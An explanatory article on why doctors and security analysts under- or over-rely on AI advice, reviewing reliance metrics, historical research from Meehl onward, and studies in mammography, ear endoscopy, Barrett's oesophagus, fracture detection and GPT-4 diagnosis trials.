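# Under-Reliance on AI in Medicine and Security: Why Professionals Discount AI Advice and How AI-Assisted Decisions Can Be Designed

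## What trust and reliance mean in a clinic and a security team

Under-reliance on AI means rejecting or underweighting an AI system's advice when that advice is correct or would have improved the decision. Researchers study it mainly in AI-assisted decisions, where an AI advises and a person decides. Hospitals and computer security teams both work this way, and over-reliance matters as much in both. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice when one's own judgement or a check would have avoided the error. The research is older than modern AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared prison psychiatrists' predictions of which prisoners would break parole with those of a simple formula. Engineers who studied pilots and plant operators later supplied much of the vocabulary.

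### A radiologist and an analyst

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to read with an AI system. A radiologist who used it first read the scan without the AI's opinion, apart from a "normal" tag on scans it rated as clearly harmless. If she judged a scan normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the system showed an alert and marked the suspicious region. She then accepted or rejected the alert based on the images, her first reading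 and the mark, and the radiologists still made the recall decision. If she wrongly dismisses an alert, a cancer goes on growing, and if she wrongly accepts one, a healthy woman may go through days of worry and an invasive test.

The analyst works in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes first-tier analysts who triage incoming alerts, sorting them by urgency, and pass the serious ones to colleagues who investigate and contain the attack. The paper cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them for lack of time. Suppose software has scored each alert in such a queue by severity and recommends quarantining a file. The analyst sees the log entries and the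 score, and she may also know which server runs the payroll. If she dismisses a real intrusion, the attacker gains time. Organisations already took an average of 204 days to notice a breach, according to a 2024 IBM report that the paper cites. If she acts on a false alert, she may shut down a system that people need. She approves or refuses the action, while senior staff answer for policy and compliance.

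The two jobs differ most in the volume of alerts. The German radiologists saw an alert on fewer than one scan in a hundred, so they could give each alert a proper second look. The security analyst gets too many to do that.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, so researchers measure it from the person's decisions. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows.

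Suppose an AI gives a doctor 100 recommendations, 90 of them correct, and she accepts them all. She makes ten errors, none of them from under-reliance. If the scans or the patients' notes would have exposed six of the errors, those six are over-reliance and the other four are bad luck. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that how often people agree with an AI cannot show whether they rely on it well, because someone who simply complies with an accurate system scores well without telling good advice from bad.

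People may also fail to rely on an AI for reasons other than distrust. In the German study, some radiologists unexpectedly used the AI-supported viewer only for scans the AI had tagged as normal. They read the rest in their old software, which could not show the AI's alerts. They did this partly for convenience. For some of the study the new viewer could not zoom all four images at once, and marks made in one viewer did not display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case. Among the women whose scans both radiologists read in the old software, the AI had rated 3,140 scans as highly suspicious, but the radiologists saw none of those warnings. A department head who looked only at usage might conclude that the staff distrusted the AI on hard cases and send them on a course, when a better zoom function might have done more to increase their use of the AI.

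People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. For example, a security analyst with four thousand alerts will probably sort them by severity score even if she only half believes the score.

### From unaided decisions to full automation

AI-assisted decision-making is one level of automation. Selective automation is a higher level, in which the AI decides some cases alone, usually those where it is confident, and sends the rest to people.

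| Arrangement | Breast screening | Security operations centre |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided decision | Two radiologists read every scan without AI | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| AI-assisted decision | An alert prompts a second look; the radiologist decides | Software scores alerts, or prepares a response and waits for approval |
| Selective automation | Software clears the scans it rates as clearly normal; radiologists read the rest | Software deletes phishing emails and isolates infected machines; analysts take the uncertain or novel cases |
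| Full automation | Software reads every scan and decides on recall (hypothetical) | Software hunts, contains and repairs; people audit it from time to time |

Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of selective automation in Germany by recalculating their results as if nobody had read the 56.7% of scans that the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. But radiologists would have missed the 20 cancers that they found among those scans in the AI group.

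For security teams, Mohsin and colleagues divide the range into five levels and propose a formula for choosing among them:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is the AI's autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust, all between 0 and 1, and the two λ's are weights. For a fairly risky task with C = 0.5, R = 0.8 and both weights set to 0.5, a trust level of 0.6 gives an autonomy of 0.74. In this scheme, that means the software acts alone and analysts step in for exceptions. If trust rises to 1, autonomy also becomes 1, however dangerous the task. If trust falls to 0, autonomy is still 0.35. The formula is useful for showing which factors raise or lower autonomy, but it shouldn't be used to make staffing decisions, and it makes a great deal depend on whether the team's trust is deserved.

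### Base rates, false alarms and precision

Judging whether to follow an AI's advice requires a few statistical terms. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition being looked for. In the German study, doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. The base rate was a little higher because screening misses some cancers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test or a reader finds. It was about 70% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016, even with two radiologists reading each scan, according to figures in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

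A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning about a case in which nothing is wrong. Precision, known in medicine as positive predictive value, is the share of warnings that are correct. The German radiologists recalled about 42 women in every 1,000, and about 6 of the 42 had cancer, a precision of 14.9%. Swedish radiologists recall fewer women. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the interim results of MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish screening, radiologists with AI support recalled 22 women per 1,000 and found 6.1 cancers. Their precision was therefore roughly 28%.

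Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a detector finds 80% of real cases and correctly clears 98.5% of the others, the second figure being the one that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) gives for MASAI. Among 10,000 women of whom 80 have cancer, it finds 64 and raises about 149 false alarms, so 30% of its warnings are correct. Among 10,000 computer events of which one is an intrusion, an equally good detector raises about 150 false alarms and at most one correct one, so its precision is only around half a percent. For the same reason, the claim repeated by Mohsin and colleagues that up to 99% of security alerts can be false positives does not by itself prove that the software is bad at telling attacks from ordinary traffic.

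An AI is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about one in five of the scans it gives a 20% chance of cancer should turn out to be cancer. A score between 0 and 1 is not automatically a probability. The German system produced such a score internally, and its developers chose cut-offs so that about 60% of scans would count as normal and 1.5% would set off an alert. In that system, a scan that scores 0.9 is more suspicious than one that scores 0.8, but it does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being cancer.

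### Where the ideas came from

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a professional or a formula predicts better when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a patient will respond to treatment. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well in all of the about 20 comparisons that existed in 1954. By 1996 there were 136 such studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the professional. Those 8 had nothing obvious in common. In most of the 136 studies the professional had more information than the formula, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

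Why should this be? Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's rules almost guarantee it. Take all the patients whose recorded data are identical, and let q be the share of them who relapse. A forecaster who has only those data must give them all the same probability, p. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared distance from what happened (1 for a relapse, 0 for none), the average penalty is

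q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Nobody can change the last term. The first is zero only when p equals q, so the best possible forecast is the relapse rate, which a good statistical table estimates. A clinician can at best match the table. The argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, though, and Recht warns that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years. It also assumes that everyone accepts that the average is what matters.

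Most professionals went on using their own judgement anyway, a resistance that psychologists later studied in experiments under the name algorithm aversion. Engineers approached the problem differently, because pilots and plant operators already had automation and had to decide when to use it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley separated misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and many of those to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate. Their third term, abuse, describes managers and designers automating a job without due regard for how that affects the performance of the people who remain. An analyst who ignores her alerts may therefore be reacting to a mistake made by designers or managers.

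Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), connected these failures to trust. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, they write, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Trust that exceeds the system's capability leads to misuse. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capability leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers. The aim is therefore trust that matches capability. Lee and See also call this calibration, but here the term refers to the person's trust, not the AI's probabilities.

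A single overall level of trust is too crude. Lee and See want trust to vary with the function and the moment, so an analyst might trust software on phishing emails but doubt it on a kind of attack that is new to it. A trusting disposition also doesn't make someone careless. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This is a reason to be wary of using attitude questionnaires to identify who over-relies on automation.

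### When rejecting advice is reasonable

Rejecting advice is under-reliance only if the advice was correct or would have improved the decision, and sometimes a professional has good reason to think otherwise. In the standard example, from Meehl, a table of past behaviour gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the table. The leg is not among the recorded data used in the calculation above, so the proof no longer applies.

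Broken-leg cases, in which a person knows an important fact that the AI lacks, occur in both workplaces. The European Society of Breast Imaging's guidance, *ESR Essentials*, describes an AI model that read mammograms without access to the woman's earlier ones. A radiologist who finds the same shadow, unchanged, on a scan from years ago has a reason to discount that model's warning. A security analyst may know that an odd midnight login belongs to a contractor whom the analyst's manager asked to work late. Mohsin and colleagues list this lack of context among the main weaknesses of AI in security.

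But extra information helps less than it seems to. The model without the earlier scans still outperformed 61% of the 101 radiologists in the comparison. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, school records, personality inventories, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and the school record predicted women's grades about as well and men's grades better.

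Meehl's answer was to check how often a clinician who insists that a case is different has been right when she said so before. The German figures allow a rough version of this check. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, about 1%, had cancer. (Some of these recalls may have been prompted by a second reader who never saw the tag.) When radiologists changed their minds after an alert, 541 recalls led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 38%. On these numbers, going against the AI's "normal" tag was usually a mistake. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Most of those women had no further tests, so Eisemann and colleagues could not tell whether the rejections had spared them needless procedures or missed their cancers, and left that question to a follow-up two to three years later.

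## Measuring whether people under-rely

To measure how often people such as the German radiologists wrongly reject an AI's advice, researchers need to know four things about each case: what the person thought before seeing the advice, what the AI advised, what the person finally decided, and what the correct answer was. In daily work at least one of these is usually missing, so researchers run experiments to collect all four.

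### The standard procedure

The usual procedure comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this research pairs a "judge", who decides, with an "advisor". When the advisor is an AI, a doctor might, for example, record her diagnosis from a scan, see the software's diagnosis, and then record a final one. Researchers compare all three diagnoses with the truth, which might come from a biopsy or from experts who agree. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision both before and after the advice.

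If the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set out:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
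| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They summarise these outcomes in two ratios:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Suppose a doctor is at first wrong about 20 scans that the AI gets right, and she switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 75%, and she under-relied on the AI for the other five. If she is at first right about 10 scans that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her answer on eight of them, her relative self-reliance is 80%.

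Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Someone who accepts 30% of advice at random scores about 30% and 70%. On yes-or-no questions, the two ratios add up to about 100% for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, so only a higher total is evidence that someone can.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. They accepted 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice, so they can hardly have been telling the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

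### When the answer is a number

Many judgements are numbers, such as the probability that an alert is a real attack. For these, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20%, the software puts it at 60% and she settles on 30%, her weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. If the advice equals her first estimate, the weight has no value. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down.)

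Whether 0.25 is too little depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If the analyst's errors are independent of the software's, and neither estimate leans consistently high or low, the average squared error is smallest when the advice has a weight of

s² ÷ (s² + a²)

where s is the standard deviation of the analyst's errors and a that of the software's. If her errors are typically twice as large, the weight should be 4/5. A weight of 0.25 would then be a clear case of automation neglect, which means giving AI advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. If both estimates draw on the same evidence, their errors tend to coincide and the right weight changes, a complication that economists have built into a model of how radiologists update their beliefs.

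### An example from ear medicine

The tables in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) contain nearly everything needed to calculate the two ratios, though the paper does not calculate them. Thirteen clinicians at a hospital in Seoul each looked at 100 photographs of eardrums and classified each one as chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later they saw the same photographs in a different order, with the AI's diagnosis. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 correctly.

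In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases, and 379 of the resulting answers were correct. All 379 count as correct AI reliance, because the AI was right and the clinician's first diagnosis was wrong. The clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in the other 104 cases and gave the right answer in 33. The AI must have been wrong in those 33, so it was right in at most 71 of the 104. Relative AI reliance was therefore at least 379/450, or 84%.

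The true figure is slightly higher, because with three possible diagnoses the clinician and the AI can choose different wrong ones. The AI misread five photographs, so it gave wrong advice in 65 assessments. Given this and the study's counts of right and wrong first answers, clinicians rejected between 64 and 69 correct recommendations, and their relative AI reliance was about 85%.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician ended up with the right answer, out of those where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Clinicians ended up with the wrong answer in 13 of these cases and the right one in at most 33, so the ratio was at most 33/46, or 72%. This figure is much less certain than the other because all these cases come from the same five photographs.

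Over-reliance was the bigger problem as a rate, but not in absolute numbers. Clinicians gave up at least 28% of the right answers that the AI wrongly contradicted and refused only about 15% of the corrections it offered. But because the AI was seldom wrong, they lost 13 right answers and passed up at least 64 corrections. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for over-reliance that divides by all disagreements, which gives 2.6% (13/499) for the same 13 lost answers. Such percentages therefore can't be compared across studies without checking the denominators.

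The same counts show that the clinicians did worse than the AI would have done alone. By rejecting advice, they avoided at most 33 of its errors but lost at least 64 of its correct answers. They were right in 90% of assessments with the AI's help, up from 64% without it, but would have been right in 95% if they had accepted every recommendation.

Acceptance varied with seniority:

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
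|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Advice accepted | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) |
| Right after accepting | 48 of 50 | 152 of 157 | 179 of 188 |
| Right after rejecting | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |
| Relative AI reliance | at least 76% | at least 90% | at least 82% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

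The professors had some reason to accept the AI's advice less often, since it was wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it. But they also rejected a larger share of its correct advice than the senior residents did, and scored lower than them. When junior residents rejected the advice, they were right only one time in six. Each group had so few clinicians that one or two stubborn people could account for much of the difference.

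The three-month gap also adds noise. In 33 assessments, a clinician who had been right at first saw the AI agree and still gave a wrong final answer. Yi and colleagues think these clinicians read the same photograph differently on different days. This happened in about 4% of the assessments where the AI agreed with a correct first answer, so one or two of the 13 lost answers probably have the same cause. The clinicians may also have learned something in the meantime, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was.

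### Simpler measures and their traps

A department without this much data could count how often staff accept advice, but that count doesn't separate correct advice from wrong advice. One such measure is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the AI's answer. In the ear study it was 79%, and 16 of those switches were to wrong advice.

Scores that combine accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice can rise just because people follow a usually correct AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another when the AI explained its advice, but there was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

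Agreement with the AI is an even poorer guide to reliance, because people can reach the same answer on their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The ear professors matched their AI in 224 of 300 assessments (75%) before they had seen any of its answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI's help. They did not count a case as reliance if the person's first answer already matched the advice. About half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review follow an older scheme that uses only the advice and the final answer. Under that scheme, a person who answers wrongly, sees the AI give the same answer and keeps it counts as over-relying.

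Leaving out these cases requires a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice, and asking for one changes what people do. Someone who has committed to a diagnosis has already thought about the case and may be reluctant to back down. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their own experiment. A hospital whose doctors see the advice immediately should therefore expect different results, quite possibly with more over-reliance. Researchers can instead train a model on people's unaided decisions and use its prediction in place of the first answer, though this is also an approximation. Override logs from live use often contain no first answer.

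Questionnaires are easier to run, but people's ratings of their own reliance only partly match their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Following advice more often also doesn't mean following it well. In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more had slightly higher relative AI reliance and slightly lower relative self-reliance. If trust scores rise after a training course, staff may be accepting more good advice, more bad advice or both.

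The two ratios also have a weakness because they judge every decision by how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and distinguishes it from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better when the decision was made.

Schemmer and colleagues needed plenty of wrong advice to study, so they chose hotel reviews on which the AI, normally 86% accurate, was right only half the time. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants who saw no explanations were right 55.5% of the time unaided. Because the questions were yes-or-no, these participants were right more often than the AI when they disagreed with it. Anyone who could not tell good advice from bad would therefore have done best to ignore all of it, and would have received a relative AI reliance of zero. Schemmer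 and colleagues nevertheless described the actual figure of 29.6% as showing "severe" under-reliance.

### Comparing people with the best use of their information

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a fairer standard. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and who knows how often the person and the AI are right in cases of that kind. The ideal decision-maker picks the answer with the higher expected payoff, in which a missed intrusion can count as far worse than a false alarm. People under-rely if, when they and the AI disagree, they accept its advice less often than the ideal decision-maker would.

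Suppose an analyst and her software disagree about 100 alerts, and either she or the software is right each time. On 60 alerts from office computers, the software is right 90% of the time. On 40 alerts from test servers, whose odd behaviour makes it less accurate, it is right 40% of the time. Always siding with the software gives 54 + 16 = 70 correct decisions, and always siding with the analyst gives 30. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two scores the rational baseline. The best policy is to accept the software's advice on office computers and reject it on test servers. This gives 54 + 24 = 78 correct decisions, which is the rational benchmark. In hindsight, even someone who followed this policy perfectly would seem to have under-relied 16 times and over-relied six times.

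People can fall short of the benchmark by accepting too much or too little advice overall, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or by accepting it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. If the analyst accepts only 40 recommendations, all about office computers, she makes 36 + 2 + 24 = 62 correct decisions. Nobody who accepts just 40 could do better, so her shortfall of 16 is all reliance loss. Her colleague accepts 60, the ideal number, but 10 of them concern test servers. He makes 68 correct decisions, and his shortfall of 10 is all discrimination loss. Telling him about the test servers would help, but telling him to trust the software more would not. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 8 here.

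They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers blamed over-reliance for the lack of benefit from the AI's explanations. People did accept too much advice, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, also about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their opinions. Even with excellent training, such a team has almost no chance of beating the AI alone.

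The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, while others gave their own answer before seeing it. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that the people who answered first accepted closer to the ideal amount of advice (less reliance loss) but were slightly worse at choosing which advice to accept (more discrimination loss).

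The method needs a lot of data. If every case is unique, as X-rays are, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for the ideal score. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not cover numerical estimates that fall between the two. Researchers also cannot tell from a large discrimination loss whether people misjudge the AI or themselves.

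A hospital or security team could use the same idea before it buys a system. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the AI's predictions as well as the staff's existing decisions, and test the method on chest X-rays. If the gain is close to zero, the staff lose little by ignoring the AI, even if it is very accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes the value of an AI's output on its own, which benchmarks measure, from its value when combined with what the professional already knows. A buyer could also calculate the gain from adding the staff's decisions to the AI's predictions. If that gain is close to zero, the staff know little that the AI's predictions do not already reflect.

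## How doctors respond to AI advice

Some doctors under-rely on AI, but in several studies doctors accepted too much of its advice. Many studies, including the best-known trial, don't record enough to measure reliance.

### Two trials of GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest chatbots, alongside their usual reference sources. Graders marked the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

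Some of the doctors may have seen the right answers and rejected them, but the scores can't show whether they did. The researchers had prepared a careful prompt, while the doctors wrote their own without any training. GPT-4 may have given many of them worse answers than it gave the researchers, or they may have asked it only about details.

Goh's group got a different result in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). In this trial, 92 doctors received information about five patients in stages and decided what to do, such as which tests or treatments to order. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, while GPT-4 alone outscored unaided doctors by 7.3 points. Access therefore closed about nine-tenths of the gap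 between unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone, compared with about an eighth in the first trial. These fractions are rough, because GPT-4's score in the second trial came from only 25 attempts.

The scoring may explain some of the contrast. In the second trial, graders gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones, so a doctor could add GPT-4's ideas to her own without losing points. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the benefit of GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 to 3.7 points when the researchers adjusted for length. The type of task probably matters less, because the second trial included some diagnostic questions and the gain on those was about 12 points, larger than on the treatment questions.

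The assisted doctors also spent about two minutes longer on each case. They scored higher and don't seem to have made dangerous mistakes more often. Graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of their answers and 7.5% of the unassisted doctors' answers.

### Correct advice rejected

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) measured under-reliance more directly in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition, the lining of the gullet changes, usually after years of acid reflux, and the changed tissue sometimes becomes cancerous. They analysed how 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gullet with a camera, judged 96 videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. Pathologists had examined tissue from every case, and about half the videos showed cancer or its precursors.

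The endoscopists gave a wrong final answer despite correct advice in 165 of 1,034 decisions, or 16%. This figure understates the problem because in most decisions the endoscopist was right without help. When their unaided answer was wrong and the AI was right, the endoscopists corrected themselves in only 86 of 240 decisions, a relative AI reliance of 36%, compared with about 85% for the ear doctors in Seoul. When their unaided answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 50 of 70 decisions, a relative self-reliance of 71%.

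The endoscopists accepted 36% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 29% of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. This hurt their accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of the disagreements. They were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have produced about 16% more correct assessments. The gain would have been nearer 11 percentage points, because the endoscopists would have lost the 55 right answers they gave when the AI was wrong.

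Roser and colleagues also conclude that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. Their evidence is weak. It depends on 11 decisions in which an endoscopist was right unaided, the AI agreed, and the endoscopist still gave a wrong answer with the AI. Four experts made five of these 11 errors. But the ear doctors sometimes did the same thing, apparently because they read a photograph differently on different days. A better test is how often each group accepted advice that contradicted them:

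| | Experts (4) | Others (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Right with AI | 74% | 75% |
| Correct advice accepted | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

The experts did accept correct advice less often than the others, but there were only four experts, so the gap could be due to chance. They were also consistently more confident, although they were barely more accurate without the AI.

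Questionnaires alone would not have revealed this. The participants who answered the survey found the system easy to use and rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 on harmless tissue and 3.4 on cancerous or precancerous tissue. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, participants often could say only that it "did not feel right". They may have overlooked a useful clue in how steady the AI's highlighting was. It was steady in 82% of the cases where endoscopists switched to a right answer and 38% of those where they switched to a wrong one.

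### Warnings, all-clears and delays

Doctors may respond differently to an AI's warning than to its all-clear. In two Danish emergency departments, doctors, nurses and other staff make a first assessment of X-rays, and specialists review the images afterwards, normally the next day. An AI tool draws a red box around any fracture it detects. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 of a possible 86 staff. All but two said that the tool made them more confident when it found a fracture. Only 32 said that it made them more confident in ruling out a fracture when it found none, and 21 disagreed.

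Jul and colleagues found this surprising, because developers usually design such tools to raise some false alarms rather than miss fractures. An all-clear should therefore be more reliable than an alarm. For example, if 250 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, a tool that finds 90% of fractures and correctly clears 90% of the other patients will flag 300 patients, of whom 225 (75%) have a fracture. It will clear 700, of whom 675 (96%) have none.

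But staff also examine the patient. If they put the chance of a break at 80% before X-raying a swollen, crooked wrist, the chance is still about 31% after the same tool gives the all-clear. It would be reasonable to discount the all-clear for that patient, but not for one with a slight ache. The survey measured confidence in general, so it can't show whether staff made this distinction or whether they treated anyone differently as a result.

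Radiologists did act on an AI's reassurance in a mammography experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, and flagged 444 as suspicious without AI and 352 with it. With the AI, they raised 69 fewer false alarms but also flagged 23 fewer cancers. The AI alone would have raised 15 false alarms, compared with the assisted radiologists' 57, but it would have flagged 34 fewer cancers than they did. Whether the radiologists relied on the AI too little or too much depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable to catch one more cancer.

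The experiment also shows that laboratory conditions can change doctors' behaviour. When radiologists first read the same examinations in routine screening, without AI and among those of thousands of healthy women, they flagged only 258. Radiologists who see cancer in half their cases suspect it more readily, so there are more false alarms for the AI to prevent. The endoscopists in the Barrett's study also saw far more disease than they would in a normal clinic, where their acceptance rates may be different.

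Results from routine screening are more encouraging. In the German programme, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Among recalled women, 17.9% had cancer when radiologists used AI, compared with 14.9% when they didn't. The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so an AI can help even if doctors don't accept every warning. The study was not randomised, and differences that the adjustment missed may have contributed to these results.

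Advice can also arrive too late. When the Danish staff explained why they sometimes didn't use the fracture tool, 21 mentioned the wait for its result, 14 a lack of trust in it and five their confidence in their own diagnosis. The result took eight minutes on average and up to 23. If someone already had the X-ray open, the result didn't appear until they closed and reopened the image. By then they might have asked a senior colleague or made the decision. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on, and attributes this to exhaustion.

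### Whether the source matters

If doctors object to algorithms as such, they should respond differently to the same advice when they think a person gave it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant looked at eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

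The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while the other doctors showed no clear preference. But labeling the advice as coming from an AI had no clear effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, whereas the quality of the advice had a large effect. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis about half the time and the other doctors about 62% of the time. A hospital that relied only on the radiologists' opinions of the advice would have overestimated how well they would resist bad advice from an AI.

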